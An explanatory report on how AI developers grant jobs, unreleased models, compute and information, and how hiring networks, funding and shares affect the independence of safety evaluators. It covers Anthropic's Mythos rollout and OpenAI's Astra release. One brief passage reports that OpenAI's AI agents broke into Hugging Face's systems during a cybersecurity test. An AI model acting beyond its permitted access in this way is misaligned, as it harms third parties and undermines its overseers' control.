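# Preferential access and concentrated influence inside AI developers, and the independence of oversight

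## What is preferential access, and who oversees an AI developer?

In AI governance, preferential access means access to jobs, models, computing power, information or partnerships that an AI developer gives to some people or organizations and not to others. AI developers here are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a few such companies, and much of what outsiders need to judge their work exists only inside them. Their choices about whom to hire, give access to and share information with therefore affect both what they build and what outsiders can learn about it.

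All companies choose whom to hire and keep some secrets. The worry about AI is that these choices are subject to fewer outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

### What a developer hands out

People in safety posts help decide which dangers the company tests for, how thoroughly it tests, and whether a bad result should delay a release. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict built into the job, in which companies push their safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. So it matters who gets these posts and how much they would lose by refusing.

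An unreleased model is one that the public cannot use, though the developer's staff may already be using it. In a restricted release, the developer gives a model, or its most powerful functions, only to selected customers or partners. People with either kind of access can learn what AI can do, and use it, before the rest of the world. Few other people can report on these models. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer might run certain dangerous systems only internally, or offer a few customers versions with fewer guardrails, in which case tests of the public product would miss them.

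A research idea can't be pursued without an allocation of compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Outside evaluators need compute too, since a serious test means running a model many times. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the compute, data, funding and model access it requires. The paper examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that design authority without authority over these resources never gave more than partial independence. Kenya's AI Safety Institute illustrates the difference between the two kinds of authority. In a 2025 joint exercise of government institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows that Kenya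 ran a model.

Preferential access also includes access to non-public information, such as training records, incident reports, internal test results, and minutes of meetings where a release was approved. Without this information, an outsider can rarely tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the secrecy is justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: certain details would help malicious actors, and others, such as compute and training information, are commercially sensitive.

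Partnerships bring revenue and often an early look at upcoming products. They also give the partner a stake in the developer's reputation. Accenture, a consulting firm, promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses and has also agreed to evaluate Anthropic's safety. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* pointed out this double role, which the two companies' press releases did not address.

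People who have one of these goods tend to have the others. Someone in a safety post usually also sees unreleased models and internal documents, so they know what else to ask for. An outsider who has none of these goods may not know that a relevant document exists.

### Overseers inside and outside the company

Oversight begins with the company's own people. Safety teams test models and advise on releases. The board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, and a trust at Anthropic and a foundation at OpenAI have a say in who sits on those companies' boards. In principle, these people can see nearly everything, but the company pays them, or they owe their seats to people they are supposed to check. This limits their independence. Brundage and colleagues do not consider even an internal audit department, which has some distance from the product teams, independent enough on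 its own to reassure outsiders.

Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. They include the non-profits METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced models, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

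An auditor systematically checks a company's claims against its records and a standard, then gives a conclusion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist for advanced AI at the end of 2025. The law has since begun to change. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

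Governments take part through public institutes and regulators. Public institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and can draw on state money and classified knowledge, but they have often gained access by agreement. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint test of a model, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute had access under a voluntary arrangement, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. A regulator can demand documents without the company's consent. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has opened an inquiry into the leading developers.

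The press and the courts oversee AI developers without testing their models. Reporters can publish information that is confidential under a contract, if someone is willing to talk. A court can order a company to hand over documents it would never show an evaluator, though usually only after someone has been harmed and sued.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. IESBA (2025), the international board that writes their ethics code, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that would compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the reviewer's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had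 suffered. This imagined third party knows the relevant facts and weighs them impartially, so a reviewer does not fail the test because of a trivial tie or a rumour.

The second part is useful because nobody can inspect a state of mind. It focuses on conflicts of interest, which are financial, professional or personal ties that could influence a judgement, or that people could reasonably think influence it. IESBA sorts the threats into five kinds, each with an obvious form in AI.

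| Threat | What it means | How it could arise in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the judgement | The evaluator owns shares in the developer |
| Self-review | The reviewer assesses earlier work of their own | A former employee tests a safeguard that she helped to build |
| Advocacy | The reviewer promotes the client's position | The evaluator's firm also sells the developer's products |
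| Familiarity | A long or close relationship breeds sympathy | The evaluator's friends run the team under review |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the reviewer | The evaluator fears that no second invitation will come |

METR has disclosed several ties of this sort. In one report, it said that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. According to NPR, METR also said that it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees and decides its own research methods. These facts affect how independent METR appears, but they don't show whether any particular METR judgement was influenced.

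Evaluators also need the resources to act on their own judgement. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent only if evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and sustain the work over time. An evaluator who is free from influence but lacks access to a model and lasting funding may still find out very little.

### Four levers

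According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Much of that control comes from developers' power to select an evaluator, pay it, give it access and edit its report.

Suppose a developer called Tarn is about to release a model that is good at biology. It could have the model tested by Osier, which published a harsh report on Tarn's last model, or by Pell, which has never written about Tarn. Tarn selects Pell and pays it $400,000, a third of Pell's income for the year. It admits Pell to the finished model for four days, but not to the version without safeguards or to records of how Tarn's own staff have used the model. Pell finds that the safeguards fail under one kind of questioning and describes the failure in detail in its report. Tarn then edits the report. The contract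 lets it remove confidential passages before publication, and it removes the details and the failure rate. According to the published report, Pell found some weaknesses and no evidence of severe risk within the scope of its tests. This is true, and nobody has bribed or threatened anyone, but a reader still comes away with a more favorable picture of the model than Pell had.

Real cases of each are easy to find, though less clear-cut. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation. SecureBio agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. According to AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, such work often needs 20 working days or more.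 As for editing, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential material but does not seek approval over whole reports.

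A developer can influence an evaluator without trying to. Brundage and colleagues argue that it is not enough to bar fees that depend on the result, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the evaluation field, gives the example of an invented evaluator who gets a job offer from the developer during the evaluation and worries that he will lose both the job and the next invitation if his report is lukewarm. The story is not evidence that this has happened, but the incentive in it is real enough, and it would not appear in any contract between the two sides.

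A developer can have good reasons to restrict what an evaluator sees or publishes. It has to keep dangerous biological information out of print, and it may reasonably fear that an evaluator will take the developer's methods to a rival. As a partial remedy, the evaluator can tell readers how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four developers, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it.

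### Unequal access, concentrated influence, biased oversight

In these debates, people often conflate the claims that access is unequal, that influence is concentrated, and that oversight is biased. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Showing that access is unequal requires a list of who received what, when and on which terms, which can be compiled from contracts, announcements and evaluators' own disclosures. Few people dispute that access is unequal. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users as of December 2025, and only a select few had more. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* has since described three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic with different rights to publish. Unequal access is not wrong in itself, because it would be reckless to give every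 applicant a model with its safeguards off.

Concentrated influence requires more evidence. The evidence should show that the same people, or people closely tied to one another, hold safety posts, sit on the boards, work at the evaluators and are among the funders. It should also show that decisions went their way when others with standing disagreed, which requires minutes, records of vetoes, and the requests for compute that the company granted and refused. A chart of shared employers and friendships shows only the overlap, and a field of a few dozen organisations will have plenty of overlap whatever anybody intends. Developers hold most of the records that would show whether the overlap affected decisions.

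Bias is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires estimating what an equally able overseer without the tie would have concluded from the same evidence. Researchers could look for it by having tied and untied evaluators test the same model, by comparing drafts with published reports, or by checking whether later incidents contradict tied evaluators' reassuring reports more often than those of untied evaluators. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, and METR still wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is evidence against the idea that ties determine evaluators' conclusions, but we can't tell from one report whether METR would have been harsher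 without its ties to Anthropic, or whether a newer evaluator with more to lose would have published the same thing.

Weak oversight is also easy to mistake for biased oversight. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which made its test narrower regardless of the testers' loyalties, and it disclosed the shortfall.

Safeguards against bias don't require proof of it. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties steps aside from the case (recusal), and no one has to show that she would have ruled badly. The same reasoning would justify removing a conflicted evaluator from an assessment because of the appearance of bias alone, without implying that the evaluator is dishonest.

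### Why the best judges tend to have ties

Experts with no ties to AI developers are scarce, so developers and governments can't simply rely on them. The people best able to judge a developer usually need it to give them access, and many have worked for a developer or may want to. Company insiders have access but lack credibility, as Brundage and colleagues put it, while outsiders may be free of conflicts but often can't see enough. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues add in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the expertise and data is in the private sector, and that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from developers have a reason to keep them happy. Many experts also hold shares in AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all of them would leave too few qualified auditors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical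 systems and once worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that expertise will probably mean "their careers have crossed".

The need for access has grown as developers use their own models more. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no examination of a finished model could have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that hopes to work inside developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing holds regardless. This argument is the main case for embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working within a developer for a time. Anthropic began admitting them in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with some in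 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of employee-level access, meaning access comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors.

Public bodies avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on a developer's fees. They still have to recruit from the same small pool of people, and most governments struggle to build and keep this kind of expertise. An evaluator can avoid the problem entirely by refusing privileged access, but then it tests the same product as any paying customer and learns little about the systems the developer uses internally.

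## How do hiring and personal ties concentrate influence?

The pool of experts from which developers, evaluators and governments all recruit is small partly because of how people get into it. Newcomers usually need a recommendation from someone already in the field, and many pass through the same few training programmes. A handful of funders pay for much of this training, and charities of the same kind also support organisations that check developers. Each step makes sense to the people who take it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay from within effective altruism, argues that the resulting concentration emerged without anyone choosing it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it ranks AI safety among its top causes. Moloch is its nickname for a trap that people build together without wanting it.)

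### Hiring by recommendation

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs an AI safety fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a field with plenty of talented juniors and very few senior people to supervise them. An organisation with few supervisors can't easily support a new hire who turns out to need a lot of help, so it wants the best evidence it can get about each candidate. The interviewees thought the best evidence was having worked with the person, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. A professor's letter counts for little because professors all praise their students highly.

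These are impressions from interviews, not a count of hires, and MATS Research has an interest in finding that fellowships matter. But the process is easy to imagine. Suppose two equally able people apply for a job at an evaluator, and one spent last summer working with a friend of the hiring manager. The manager knows more about her and hires her, which needn't involve favouritism. After many such decisions, the staff will look a lot like the founders' circle of acquaintances. The other candidate, perhaps from hospital safety or banking supervision, keeps losing out because nobody in the field has worked with him.

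According to MATS Research, developers mostly use their existing engineers for safety jobs that involve building safeguards into products, because this work requires knowing the company's own systems. These engineers depend less on the outside network and more on the company.

For outsiders, the usual way to earn a reference is a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). Language models screened the applications in two rounds, and mentors then ranked the people who had asked to work with them. MATS advertises mentors from the developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which test models. The future testers of a model can therefore spend a summer sharing a mentor, an office and a house with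 its future developers.

The fellows later went to work across the same organisations. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, with more than 200 at a group of employers that includes all six of those organisations. It doesn't report how many of the 200 went to developers and how many to the bodies that check them. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 24 with giving them professional connections, and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. Improved skills were the most common benefit, which suggests that fellowships do more than provide contacts, though the contacts clearly matter too.

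Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which fellows spend four months on projects that company mentors pitch to them, with about $15,000 a month for computing power. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work at Anthropic full-time. The program is partly a way for the company to evaluate potential hires. Anthropic says it has also helped many other fellows into safety work elsewhere. This is good for the field, but it means Anthropic's staff may have trained some of the people who later assess the company.

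### Funders on several sides

MATS Research says it couldn't run its upcoming fellowship programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest of the funders for which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives figures. It gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview gave $60 million in 2025 and expected to give $350 million in 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and expected to give $250 million in 2026. Few people decide where this money goes. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimates that the world has 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers.

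Evaluators also rely on a narrow set of donors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that their funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. A researcher could therefore hold a fellowship paid for by one funder, work at an evaluator that the same funder supports, and later ask it for money to start an organisation. She would have reason to care about the funder's opinion even if it never asked for anything in return.

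Some funders also take positions in the organisations they support. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS Research, reports that one person held senior positions at four organisations and that other names kept recurring. MATS Research explained that these people had long been central funders of safety organisations, which had often led to leadership or advisory roles. The contractor saw nothing improper in this. It can still weaken oversight, because a board whose members seem independent may include more than one who speaks for the same funder.

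In 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article raised the concern that the fellows would crowd out other worries about AI and benefit leading companies with ties to the network. The number of fellows doesn't show whether they had either effect.

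### Where safety researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of the size of the AI safety field, at about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. For each organisation, the author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what they call an intuitive guess.

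| Employer | Estimated full-time technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| METR | 31 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |
| All 67 active organisations | 604 |

By these estimates, the four developers employ 90 people, about 15% of the technical field, and the institute and two evaluators employ 100. These estimates don't suggest that the field is concentrated in a few companies, but the company figures are probably too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, another was surprised that Anthropic's number was so small, and the author conceded that the estimates might have missed recent growth. The estimates also leave out staff who spend only some of their time on safety, and a developer may have many of them.

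Research influence is much more concentrated than jobs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six leading American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities took part in about twice as many papers as the companies (795 against 383), yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Citations measure attention, which famous companies get easily, so these counts don't prove that the companies' research is better or that it decides what other people study. Still, students who want to work on widely read topics will often be working on a developer's questions.

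Developers also differ in how many safety staff they have. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS Research was surprised to find that two large developers, DeepSeek and xAI, had almost none. Who gets hired for safety work matters little at a developer with almost no safety team, but the lack of one makes the developer itself more worrying.

There is no good count of where the staff of evaluators and government institutes came from, or where they went next. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, but give no number. The headcount that MATS Research commissioned in 2026 covers each organisation's staff numbers and yearly spending, which wouldn't show how people move between employers. A useful count would start with everyone who worked at, say, METR or the UK institute in a given year, and record each person's previous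 and next employer, seniority and any shares they kept. It would also need a comparison with other small technical fields, such as nuclear safety, since some movement between an industry and its inspectors is normal.

### Bak-Coleman's map

There is no count of these ties, so critics have relied on maps of them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) includes an interactive chart of ties between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and evaluators. Bak-Coleman focused on the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organisations had just called for developers to use "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. He reports a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He allows for a few exceptions among the forum's members.

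One career he describes is that of Page Hedley, chief executive and co-founder of Guidelight, a member of the forum. Bak-Coleman quotes Guidelight's own website, which lists Hedley's earlier posts as policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, research fellow at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, and AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy. Hedley also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. He has therefore worked for a developer, a university, a funder and an evaluator. These posts establish his ties to those organisations, but they do not show how he would judge OpenAI, whose weaknesses he may know better than most.

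Bak-Coleman describes the map as far from exhaustive, says he used AI extensively to make it, and asks readers to report mistakes, so its links are best treated as leads to check. Even an accurate link may represent a large current grant or a brief advisory role that ended years ago, and a company's former employees include both admirers and people who left in protest.

Bak-Coleman expects the objection that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds, and he replies that his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity with ties to them funded the environmental inspectors. The comparison is a good argument for disclosure, because most people would want to know about that arrangement before relying on the inspectors' report.

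### Should safety staff hold shares?

Developers pay a large part of their staff's compensation in shares, so delaying a release may cost the employee who recommends it a lot of money. People argued about this openly when Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to work on the character and values of Claude, the company's AI model.

One critic asked him why he felt comfortable taking shares. The critic thought that anyone whose job might lead them to judge further training or release unsafe should first make sure that this judgment wouldn't cost them a fortune. Shares in one's own employer are worse than shares in the AI industry generally, because employees have far more influence over their own company's value. The critic also doubted that good character would be enough, because danger from AI will rarely be obvious and honourable people are prone to rationalise when the evidence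 is ambiguous.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing shares would remove much of it. He said shares could do harm in two ways, by biasing someone's assessment of the evidence or by giving them a reason to want an outcome that was worse for the world. He still planned to accept them for the time being, because he wanted to be able to donate more and also gave weight to his own security, his freedom to change jobs and his family. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and to keep reconsidering the decision. He noted that a cash salary can have a similar effect, since an employee may avoid making trouble for fear of losing it.

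Carlsmith replied to the broader case for divestment by arguing that it could push able people out of safety work. If safety staff had to give up their shares without compensation, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable. The most committed might accept this, but many strong researchers care somewhat about safety and also care about money, and Carlsmith thought there would be more of them as safety problems became more prominent. If a company lost those people, its safety team might have no conflict of interest but lack the skill to find the problems.

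This is a good objection to unpaid divestment, but a much weaker one to paying safety staff the equivalent in cash, which Carlsmith also discussed. That option is difficult in practice because shares in a fast-growing company may be worth many times their current price in a few years, so employees and employers could easily disagree about how much cash is equivalent. The company would also have to find the cash.

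Another Anthropic employee denied that their shares had much effect on their decisions. They had pledged half of them to charity and said they didn't notice the shares influencing them when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. They thought friends, colleagues and the pleasure of having inside knowledge distorted people's thinking far more. Others replied that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it isn't there. One added that if friends are also a source of bias, employees should have a plan for dealing with that as well as giving up their shares. Nobody in the discussion had measurements of how much shares or social ties sway safety decisions.

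The same employee acknowledged that pledging shares to charity doesn't fully remove the conflict, because the donor still wants the charity to receive more. Pledging also extends the company's influence over the field's finances. According to this employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their shares, and matches later staff one for one on up to a quarter. TNW points out that safety money comes from the same handful of companies, whether through founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. An evaluator that refused a developer's fees could still have donors whose wealth depended on that developer's success.

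### When several checks fail together

People who have trained together and move among the same employers may overlook the same things. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. These writers work for evaluation bodies and want a broader field, so they have some stake in the argument. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) hypothesises that when a few developers recruit from one small labour market, their testing habits and accounts of safety will converge.

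There is some evidence that AI companies and universities understudy the same topics. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and the use of AI in medicine and finance. Personal ties may be part of the reason, but so may academics' lack of access to data on how people use the companies' products.

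The following illustration uses invented numbers to show why a shared gap matters. Suppose that a new model has a serious flaw, and that the developer's safety team, an outside evaluator and a government institute all have a chance to raise the alarm. Each stays silent 20% of the time, either because it misses the flaw or because it decides not to speak. If their failures are independent of one another, the chance that all three stay silent is

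0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that half of each check's silence has a single shared cause. Perhaps the people at all three learned from the same mentors that this kind of flaw isn't worth looking for. The shared cause operates 10% of the time, and when it does, everyone is silent. In the other 90% of cases, each check fails separately, with a probability *q* that brings its total back to 20%:

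0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, so *q* = 0.111.

The chance that all three stay silent is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 0.101, or about 10.1%.

That is more than twelve times as high as before, although each check is just as reliable. Reviewing the three organisations one at a time would therefore reveal no difference. The result depends on how much of the silence is shared, which nobody has measured for AI. If the shared part were a tenth instead of a half, all three would fail about 2.6% of the time.

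Adding more checks from the same circle hardly helps. If half of the silence is shared, a fourth such check lowers the chance that all of them stay silent only from 10.1% to 10.0%. A fourth check from outside the circle, whose failures are independent of the others', would lower it to about 5.1% even if it stayed silent half the time. So an outsider who is much worse at the job can be more useful than another expert who thinks like the first three.

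### The case for close networks

Developers should not replace the experts with outsiders, because so few people work in each specialty that excluding everyone with a tie could leave some dangers untested. Brundage and colleagues describe a young field in which evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by AI systems, and Transluce on examining the inner workings of models. All the specialist organisations they counted were in the United States or the United Kingdom. The outsider in the illustration is also useful only if she can recognise the flaw at least some of the time.

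Trust between people who know each other also has value. An engineer who has worked with an evaluator knows whether she can keep a secret, and may tell her which test results looked odd or which safeguard the team rushed, while a stranger is more likely to get the approved document. Shared experience saves time too, which matters when an evaluator has only a few days with a model. People who share a developer's views can still criticise it. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have values and opinions about AI, and ask only that these not determine their findings in advance.

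These advantages help more with finding a problem than with telling the public about it. An evaluator who learns something from a friend in confidence may be unable to publish it without betraying the friend. Readers also cannot judge how much a private relationship has affected a report, so an evaluator's close ties are a poor reason for them to accept its conclusions.

The field is also partly responsible for its shortage of experts, since hiring by recommendation keeps out people whom nobody can vouch for. Some employers interviewed by MATS Research suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as longer fellowships do. Kalkar and colleagues propose independent proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use. Either approach could let a bank examiner or a hospital safety engineer show that she was good at the work before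 she knew anyone in the field.

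## Who gets the strongest models and the compute first?

People who check an AI model can find only what their access and computing power let them look for. With a new model, developers usually give both to their own staff first, then to chosen outside testers and government institutes, then to selected partners, and finally to paying customers. The stages can overlap, and a developer may stop before the last one.

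### From staff to paying customers

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's system card for it (a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so it first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. On 7 April, six weeks after staff got the model, Anthropic announced that selected partners could use it for cyber defence, though many of them had already had it for several weeks.

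Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Fifteen weeks after the first internal use, it released Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model with safeguards that block risky requests.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's Mythos models |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
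| 2 June | Anthropic extends the offer to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and existing partners can move to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic cuts off all customers from both new models after a US government order |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but can't use it directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

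The dates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are less exact. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and released the model on 3 September, so versions of it existed inside the company for at least several weeks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, through OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders, and that paying customers would get it "in the coming days". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the wait annoyed some users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. OpenAI's staff may have to wait too, because its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that models like Astra must pass before internal use.

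Developers spend much of the gap between internal use and public release testing models and adding safeguards, so the gap isn't evidence of favouritism. But during that time, outsiders depend on the company to notice its own mistakes. Anthropic admits in its system card that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Nobody could have checked for them without Anthropic's permission.

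In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect public information on how long outside testers get, then spot-checked the results. Many models had outside tests before release, but the developers hadn't disclosed how long the tests lasted.

Paying customers don't all get models at the same time either. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and reports that the companies sometimes released models late in the EU and UK or not at all.

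### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose who received Mythos Preview in a restricted release it called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported at the launch that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year and wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It describes the other 40 or so recipients only as organisations that build or maintain critical software.

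This criterion is sensible because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including people who will never use the model. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. The flaw, which the maintainers have since fixed, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

The partners gained a head start on finding such flaws in their own products. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first fifty organisations. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much safer anyone became, because it counts flaws found rather than repaired, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking and repairing them had become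 the bottleneck.

Several partners also had commercial ties to Anthropic or stood to gain in their own markets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Google develops rival models. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, including to organisations that had no access to Mythos Preview. These interests do not show that Anthropic chose its partners for commercial reasons, since any list of the makers of the world's most important software would probably include Microsoft and Google.

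The choice of the next 150 organisations is harder to assess. They worked in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But the company declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Outsiders can't tell whether the lobbying worked without knowing which organisations Anthropic accepted and refused.

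The Financial Times named some of the recipients, reporting that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* said the newspaper's list of countries included Canada, Germany, India and Japan, and noted that all had close relationships with the United States. Keeping the full list secret may have a security purpose, since attackers might want to know which organizations are looking for holes in their software. Anthropic could still show the list to a regulator.

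Ten days after the expansion, the US government overrode Anthropic's choices by barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company complied by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

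Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. A partner could therefore meet all of Anthropic's criteria and still suddenly lose access to the model.

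In October, Anthropic replaced its case-by-case choices with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all including Mythos models. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software. The middle tier lets organisations carry out authorised attacks on systems to test them. The highest tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Glasswing's members move to this tier, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

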